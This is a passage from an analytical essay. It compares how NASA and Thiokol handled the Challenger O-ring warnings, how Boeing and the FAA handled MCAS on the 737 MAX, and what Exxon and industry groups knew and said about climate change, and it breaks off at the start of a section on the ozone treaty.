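Workers assembled each booster at the launch site by stacking four steel segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, about 0.28 inches thick, sealed the gap. A layer of putty kept the burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

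Thiokol's designers expected the pressure of a firing motor to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 they filled a case with water at about one and a half times that pressure, and the joint instead bent open by as much as 0.052 inches, so the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, and in the first he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

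Cost was a major factor when NASA chose Thiokol in 1973. NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but officials decided that its price advantage outweighed the technical criticisms, which they thought were easy to correct. They praised the joint's two rings for adding reliability and making leak checks cheap, and did not think the joint was dangerous.

In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The programme's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied that it was connected to the launch.

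Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the rings in flight:

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | They did not raise it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accept it, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
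| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas had passed two first rings between segments, and heat had reached a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Impose a formal restriction on launches, then waive it for each flight |

One attempt to make the joint safer seems to have made the erosion worse. Technicians tested the seals by blowing air between the rings, and they raised the pressure to make sure the putty was not hiding a leak. The air punched holes in the putty, which directed jets of hot gas at the rings. According to the Rogers Commission, the share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 88% at the highest. Engineers at Thiokol and managers at Marshall knew about the holes, but preferred them to the risk of an undetected leak.

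The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the reasoning behind these approvals in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. He compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all, just as the rings were not supposed to erode.

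Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. About 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

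The shuttle's 24 successful flights were too few to establish how risky it was. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. But NASA distrusted this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

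### Warnings in 1985

The cold flight of January 1985 alarmed Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, because the grease between the rings had turned jet black. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. A booster reaches full pressure in about 0.6 seconds, so the backup ring might not seal in time even on a warm day.

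On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that if the first ring in a joint between segments failed, it was a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold. He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a full-time team. Thiokol set one up, but in October one of its managers opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

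In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion in detail. They said the lack of a good backup seal was "most critical" but also that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought this briefing alone should have led headquarters to act before the next flight. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the erosion problem to be closed in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. He said he did this "because I was asked to do it."

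### The evening of 27 January

That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall to about 22°F overnight and be about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. In a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m., they suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon.

A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber is hard and moves slowly, so the first ring might not seal before the joint opened and the backup ring became useless. Lund then presented Thiokol's advice not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

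George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled (he recalled saying "somewhat appalled"), but that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that NASA had no joint temperature limit for launch and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with a limit of 53°F. Other accounts of this remark are blunter, and Mulloy said they took it out of context.

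A weakness in the engineers' case was that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone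 disagreed, and nobody answered.

Witnesses disagree about how hard NASA pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA found the advice unacceptable and that Thiokol was ["directed to reassess"](Rogers Commission) its data.

Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break. Either way, Thiokol's managers could probably have stopped the launch by repeating their advice, given Hardy's statement. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers reversed that advice at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

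### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that on this evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. His engineers could not have met that standard. The two boosters had six such joints in total, and Feynman remarked while questioning Boisjoly that five of the seals had not failed, so nobody could have proved beforehand that they would.

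McDonald made a different argument while his colleagues were off the line. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, so a launch in the twenties would break an existing limit and nobody needed to justify a new one. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much fuel would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. He seems to have had the stronger argument, since the rings were thin and close to the outside of the booster, and so would cool faster than the fuel.

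The officials with the final say never heard the argument. Late that night Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the rings. The launch director later testified, with hindsight, that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### What the temperature records showed

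The managers that evening mistakenly compared only the flights on which the rings had suffered damage, leaving out the flights without damage. Temperatures for the flights they compared ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear relation to the damage.

With every flight included, the pattern is hard to miss. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those 20 sank, which leaves 23 flights that engineers could examine, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those seven would include all four of the coldest flights is

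7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. This overstates the case somewhat, because the dividing line comes from looking at the results.

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have reduced that to about 2%. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F depends on extending a curve 22 degrees beyond the data. Ground tests at 40°F had gone well, as Mulloy pointed out, but technicians had smoothed the putty by hand beforehand.

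The analysis supports the engineers, but it also implies that Challenger could well have returned safely. Mulloy could then have cited a 25th success, and Boisjoly's warning would have looked like a false alarm.

### Did the managers know that they were gambling?

NASA's history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, reports the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The managers' conduct would be amoral calculation only if they had known.

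Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. He left open whether the managers knew the odds. He wrote that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", perhaps to outsiders and perhaps to themselves, and that officials had "fooled themselves".

Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers believed they were following the rules. Marshall expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, and it applied the same standard on 27 January as before. Much of the testimony fits her account. Mulloy maintained that no launch rule had been broken and that resolving the problem was up to his own level of management. Even Boisjoly had presented reasons for continuing to fly at normal temperatures.

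The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture hid the use of power. In his view, managers overruled engineers because they could and because they wanted the launch. Lund's switch from thinking as an engineer to thinking as a manager is good evidence for this, since his engineers gave him no new data that would explain it. Mason did, however, recall a test in which badly cut rings had still sealed.

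The claim that managers followed the rules also needs qualifying. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch restrictions to the next level of management, but Marshall did not report the one that Mulloy imposed in 1985 and then waived six times in a row. Aldrich thought people at Marshall had simply not considered the problem serious enough to pass on.

Vaughan's explanation works well for the years of small approvals before 1986. It is less convincing for the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's managers heard a specific warning from their own specialists and set it aside. Even so, nothing in the testimony shows that any of the managers expected the joint to fail. The evidence for schedule pressure is also less direct than people often assume. It is mainly Mulloy's remark about April and Boisjoly's impression that his managers were under great pressure to launch.

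### A new engine on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Boeing's competitor Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In 2011, with American Airlines about to order the neo, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, and published its final report in September 2020.

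Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off the schedule. Boeing made avoiding this training a goal of the programme. It also promised Southwest Airlines a discount on each aircraft if the MAX required it, so any new feature that pilots had to practise in a simulator could cost Boeing money.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. At first, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was both flying at a steep angle to the air and pulling a high g-force. In 2016 engineers extended it to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A false reading from one angle sensor could now trigger it repeatedly,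 although the aircraft carried two such sensors.

The House committee found that people at Boeing had noticed some of the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. Boeing later got the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

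Those minutes come closer to a calculation than anything in the Challenger testimony, but the calculation was about training and paperwork, and the minutes do not show that anyone weighed money against an expected crash. Boeing also had no single evening when engineers said no and managers overruled them. Employees raised questions years apart, in different offices, and colleagues answered them or let them drop.

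One manager at the 737 factory, Ed Pierson, did object before the first crash. In June 2018 he urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they kept the line running. His warning was about assembly quality, which investigators did not blame for the crashes.

### When the maker's staff act for the regulator

The FAA relied heavily on self-certification, in which a manufacturer carries out the safety approval of its own product. Boeing's own employees checked much of the design on the FAA's behalf. The House committee described cases in which these employees knew of a problem but did not report it to the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing and overruled the agency's own technical specialists.

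Delegation has a serious defence. The FAA had used it for decades, during which flying became very safe, and it did not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself. But delegation depends on the manufacturer telling the regulator when a design changes, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

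The FAA had some reason to think its warning would reduce the risk, but it was relying on pilots to handle an emergency that few had practised. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. The aircraft had carried the second sensor from the start, so a lack of equipment does not explain why MCAS originally used only one.

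In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to suspend the case. A jury acquitted a former Boeing technical pilot in 2022. Prosecutors revived the case against Boeing in 2024, and a judge rejected the plea agreement that followed. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, over the objections of many of the victims' families.

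After a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA tightened its supervision of Boeing and limited how many MAXs the company could build. In autumn 2025 the FAA raised the limit and allowed Boeing's employees to resume certifying some new aircraft as fit to fly.

NASA was a public agency trying to keep to its own schedule, and a delay until the afternoon would have been a minor setback. The commercial pressure was on Thiokol, which wanted to keep NASA satisfied as a customer. Boeing was competing directly for orders, and that competition influenced the design for years before the plane carried passengers. Thiokol's engineers could ask NASA to delay a particular launch, whereas a Boeing engineer who wanted a second sensor or more training was asking the company to give up part of what it was selling.

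## What did scientists and oil companies know about climate change, and how did the companies respond?

Scientists who warned about climate change were in effect asking oil companies to sell less oil, and everyone else to use less of it or pay more. This was a much larger request than delaying a launch or adding a second sensor. The evidence comes from scientific reports, most of them public, and from company papers that journalists and lawyers obtained decades later, because no single accident prompted an inquiry.

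### What scientists knew by 1990

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared heat the ground gives off. Adding more of it to the air therefore warms the surface. In November 1965, a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle explained this to President Lyndon Johnson in an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee.

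Revelle's group was sure that carbon dioxide was increasing, because instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole had recorded a rise of 1.36% in five years. The group expected the concentration in 2000 to be about 25% above its nineteenth-century level, with a range of 14% to 30%. The Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) puts the actual rise at 15.5%, but that figure appears to be measured from 1965. The rise from the nineteenth-century level, which the group used as its baseline, was close to 30%.

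The group was much less sure about the climate. It calculated that 25% more carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how much extra water vapour (which also traps heat) the warmer air held. It called the effects "impossible to predict" quantitatively, and noted that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960. It discussed two remedies, scattering reflecting particles on the oceans, at perhaps $500 million a year, and seeding high clouds to change atmospheric circulation, but did not mention burning less fuel.

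In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable such forecasts were. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group found no reason to think that the change would be negligible, but expected the oceans to delay the visible warming by absorbing heat. In a foreword, the chairman of the board that had set up the group warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

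According to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, temperature records did not yet show a definite trend, and scientists had barely tested their models against observations. In the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), a second committee reprinted parts of Charney's report but advised caution rather than panic and recommended more research before costly action.

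On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who led a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was really warming. He also attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". Many colleagues accepted the warming but thought it was too early to be so sure of the cause.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments, was more cautious in its first report in 1990. It was certain that emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. If emissions kept growing, it expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2°C to 0.5°C). But it said natural variability might still explain much of the past century's warming, and unequivocal proof was unlikely for a decade or more. It also calculated that holding the concentration of carbon dioxide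 at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%.

In 1965, a careful government could reasonably have paid for research and done little else. By 1979 it had good reason to expect substantial warming, and to expect that proof would come late because the oceans would delay the warming. By 1990 the case for starting with the cheaper emissions cuts was strong. Deciding whether to cut emissions by 60% was harder, because the cost was certain and large, while the damage was uncertain by a factor of about three and would fall mostly on people not yet born.

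### How accurate were Exxon's projections?

Exxon ran its own climate research from the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the company's forecasts with what happened. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. Twelve of these 104 documents contained a total of 16 usable projections of global temperature. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

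The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication up to 2019, or to its last year if that was earlier. They counted it as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. A forecaster can understand the climate well and still guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn, so they also ran a second test, which measured warming relative to the extra heat that the gases trapped. They counted the results in two ways:

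| | Warming over time | Warming relative to trapped heat |
|---|---|---|
| Each projection counted separately | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Each graph or table counted once | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The study found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections.

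The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one with a quarter of the no-warming assumption's error scores 75%. The company's projections averaged 67%. Hansen's three 1988 forecasts scored between 38% and 66%.

One graph from 1982, in a briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers, implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than with 450. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same warming, and going from 450 to 600 is log₂(600/450) ≈ 0.415 of a doubling. Exxon's planners were therefore assuming about

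1.3 ÷ 0.415 ≈ 3.1°C

per doubling, almost exactly Charney's central estimate.

The study has some weaknesses. Its 16 projections are not independent, since seven came from two 1985 documents that Exxon's Brian Flannery wrote or co-wrote. A projection with wide error bars also passes the accuracy test more easily than one with narrow bars. Supran and colleagues say that Exxon's scientists did not stress uncertainty, and they cite a margin of ±21%, but that margin is for the average of all the projections, so it is weak evidence of how unsure any one scientist was. Charney's margin for a single estimate was ±50%. The forecasts also look more certain now that we know they came true, which is the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

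Supran and colleagues are not neutral, and they disclose this. Two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. They also received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had earlier helped to pay for journalism about what Exxon knew. These ties don't change the arithmetic, which anyone can check against the published graphs.

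Half of the 16 projections come from published papers, so Exxon did not keep its climate science secret. Governments had equally good forecasts from their own scientists. The charge against Exxon therefore depends on how its public statements compared with what its scientists told it.

### What Exxon told the public

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

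An internal memo from 1988 proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation". The next year he wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013.

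Scientists as well as executives emphasized uncertainty. In speeches to Exxon's European affiliates, Flannery, whose 1985 paper contained the most accurate projection of all, stressed that current models could not explain the climate's natural variability. He described a real problem fairly, but he left out how well his own model was doing.

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesman, Todd Spitler, said in 2023 that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", and that critics had presented well-meant internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. The company also cites a December 2019 ruling in which a New York judge found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. But the judge said he was deciding a securities case, not a climate case, so the ruling does not settle whether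 the company misled the public.

ExxonMobil's most specific criticism is of an earlier study, in which Supran and Oreskes reported in 2017 that about 80% of the internal documents they examined accepted human-caused warming, while 81% of the newspaper advertisements expressed doubt about it. The company objected that most of the advertisements came from Mobil, a separate company until 1999, while the internal documents came from Exxon. This is a good objection for the years before the merger, though Supran and Oreskes later analysed the two companies separately and stood by their conclusion. The 2023 study contains a similar error, describing Raymond as Mobil's chief executive in 1997, when he was running Exxon. But Raymond's statements after 1999, and all of Tillerson's, came from the company that employed the scientists.

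Private statements that contradict public ones are typical evidence of amoral calculation, and the oil companies' record contains more of them than the records of Chernobyl, NASA or Boeing. Exxon's executives heard the forecasts directly, so they can't claim that the warnings never reached them. But they may have believed that the costs of cutting emissions would outweigh the benefits, or they may have disbelieved their scientists, and nobody has published a memo in which they weighed the damage to other people against profit.

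### The coalition and the plan

Companies also worked through trade groups. In 1989, firms that produced or used a lot of fossil fuel set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019), employees of power, coal and oil companies made up 57% of its membership. Its income from members tripled from $1 million over 1994 and 1995 to $3 million over the next two years.

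In 1994 the coalition published a paper arguing that sceptical scientists had received too little attention. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for its members. A court later forced the primer's release, and Climate Files now hosts it as *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". He also found the sceptics' main arguments "not convincing", and Climate Files notes that these included work the coalition had promoted. The coalition dropped the primer's section on these arguments from the later version.

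Bernstein's draft is damaging, but people often claim it shows more than it does. He accepted that emissions could change the climate but thought it impossible to predict by how much or how soon. A company could honestly have cited that uncertainty to argue for delay, but promoting arguments its own adviser had rejected would have been dishonest.

In 1996 the coalition also accused the IPCC of improperly altering a chapter to remove doubts about human influence. Three weeks later Frederick Seitz, a physicist who chaired a conservative institute, made a similar charge in The Wall Street Journal, according to an article that the Global Policy Forum reprinted. The IPCC's chairman denied it. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) examined the dispute and concluded that the chapter's writers had changed it in response to reviewers, as the rules allowed.

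In April 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, drafted a communications plan. The group included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company. Their plan, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015) calls the "Roadmap" memo, stated that victory would come when average citizens "understand" uncertainties in climate science. They proposed to recruit scientists who were new to the climate debate, train them to speak to journalists, and supply material to schools. They put the cost at several million dollars.

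The New York Times obtained the plan within weeks, before anyone had formally approved it. The plan is therefore good evidence of what some people in the industry wanted, but weaker evidence of what they did. BP and Shell, by contrast, left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s, which closed in 2001.

### Did the lobbying change anything?

The best estimate of what lobbying achieved covers a single bill. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, but the Senate never voted on the bill. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, uses share prices and a betting market on the bill's chances to estimate which companies stood to gain or lose, then compares those estimates with what each company spent on lobbying.

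Both sides lobbied, but companies that expected to lose from the bill had more influence per dollar spent. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, causing $60 billion in expected climate damage. These estimates depend on a model of how spending turns into political influence, and they assume that investors judged the bill correctly. They cover companies in every industry, not just oil. Without any lobbying, the bill would still have had an estimated 45% chance of failing.

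Robert Brulle (2018) counted more than $2 billion spent lobbying the US Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, and found that fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. This shows who had the most access to politicians, but not whether that access changed votes.

The effect of public doubt is harder to measure. In a 2017 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimate of how many scientists agreed by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a petition by dissenting scientists, the increase disappeared. Doubt can evidently affect what people believe, at least for a few minutes, but votes and government decisions depend on much else.

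Voters might well have resisted expensive measures anyway. In a 2018 survey by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but most opposed paying $10. Washington State voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59% to 41%. Industry had spent little against it, though some environmental groups opposed it. The state's voters rejected a different version in 2018 by about 57% to 43%, after oil companies helped raise a record $31 million to oppose it. The two proposals differed too much for a clean comparison, but the 2016 vote shows that a carbon tax could lose badly without a large industry campaign.

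Most of the growth in emissions since 1990 has come from Asia, where governments wanted cheap energy for economic growth and American advertisements had little influence. Someone who burns a tonne of coal gets all its heat, while the damage spreads over the whole world, so governments had an incentive to delay even without industry lobbying.

But voters formed their views while companies were paying to make the science look weaker than it was, so their reluctance can't be treated as entirely separate from the companies' influence. Lobbying probably made American climate laws less likely and delayed them, perhaps by several years. The evidence falls well short of showing that lobbying caused most of the world's delay.

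### Where the lawsuits stand

Since 2017, American states and cities have tried to make oil companies pay for climate damage. Nine states and dozens of municipalities have sued in state courts, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. So far the courts have mostly considered whether such suits can proceed, not whether the companies deceived anyone.

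The most important case is now before the US Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. They allege that the companies misled the public while selling fuel they knew was harmful, and they want the companies to share the cost of wildfires, droughts and other damage. The companies deny wrongdoing and argue that only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state borders.

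Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025. The majority held that a lawsuit is not regulation merely because it may change how companies behave, according to Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies to toss climate* (2026). A dissenting judge predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue. Hawaii's top court has allowed a similar case by Honolulu, but a federal appeals court rejected New York City's, and state courts have dismissed claims by Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey.

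The Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on 5 October 2026, with the Trump administration supporting the companies. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that earlier rulings had made interstate pollution a federal matter, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was too early for the Court to step in. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the Court could split 4–4, which would let Boulder's case continue without setting a national precedent. A decision is likely by the summer of 2027. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) notes that it could determine the fate of more than two dozen similar claims.

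If the case survives, Boulder's lawyers can demand internal documents from both companies. Bernstein's primer became public this way, in lawsuits that car makers and dealers brought to block limits on vehicle emissions.

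## Why did governments limit ozone-destroying chemicals sooner than carbon dioxide?

In 1974, nine years after Revelle's group warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide, two chemists warned that some common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science, as oil companies later did with climate change, but in 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of these gases. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against the kind of climate treaty that diplomats were negotiating.

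In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that American decisions largely determined both outcomes. In his view, the United States promoted the ozone treaty and rejected the climate treaty because of each treaty's expected costs and benefits for Americans.

### Thirteen years from theory to treaty

The ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and pushed the spray out of aerosol cans. Manufacturers had adopted them because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen atom and can destroy another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Scientists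 had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer, and a 1971 estimate was that a 1% loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". Industry representatives argued that waiting another year for more research would do no harm. But American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%, at little cost.

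European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Companies warned that regulation would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and most European countries settled for voluntary codes. American policy also stalled after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. When his government began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries only to ban CFCs in sprays, which the United States had already done.

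In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The next year DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions, apparently because it had made progress with substitutes. It did not commit to ending production until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

Reagan's EPA wanted deep cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, but his budget office opposed them. According to Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. The economists found that preventing future skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even using industry's estimate of the cost.

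On 16 September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. The Americans had proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before they had to cut it, and rich countries paid into a fund, initially of $400 million, to help them.

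### What scientists had proven by September 1987

Scientists had measured the Antarctic ozone hole and understood how chlorine could destroy ozone. In 1986, a group from NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses.

When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not proven that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which none of their models had predicted, or that ozone was thinning over the rest of the world. NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported on both questions in 1988, after the signing, although Sunstein lists its work among the findings that helped lead to the treaty. Governments therefore acted on a well-supported theory, a hole whose cause was still in dispute, and forecasts of cancers that had not yet occurred.

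Governments also didn't know whether halving CFC use would be enough. In 1990 they decided it would not be, and agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

Stronger proof is therefore a poor explanation for why governments acted sooner on ozone. By 1997 the IPCC had announced that it could detect a human influence on the climate, so the climate evidence available to the Senate that year was at least as good as the ozone evidence available in Montreal in 1987.

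### The ozone layer today

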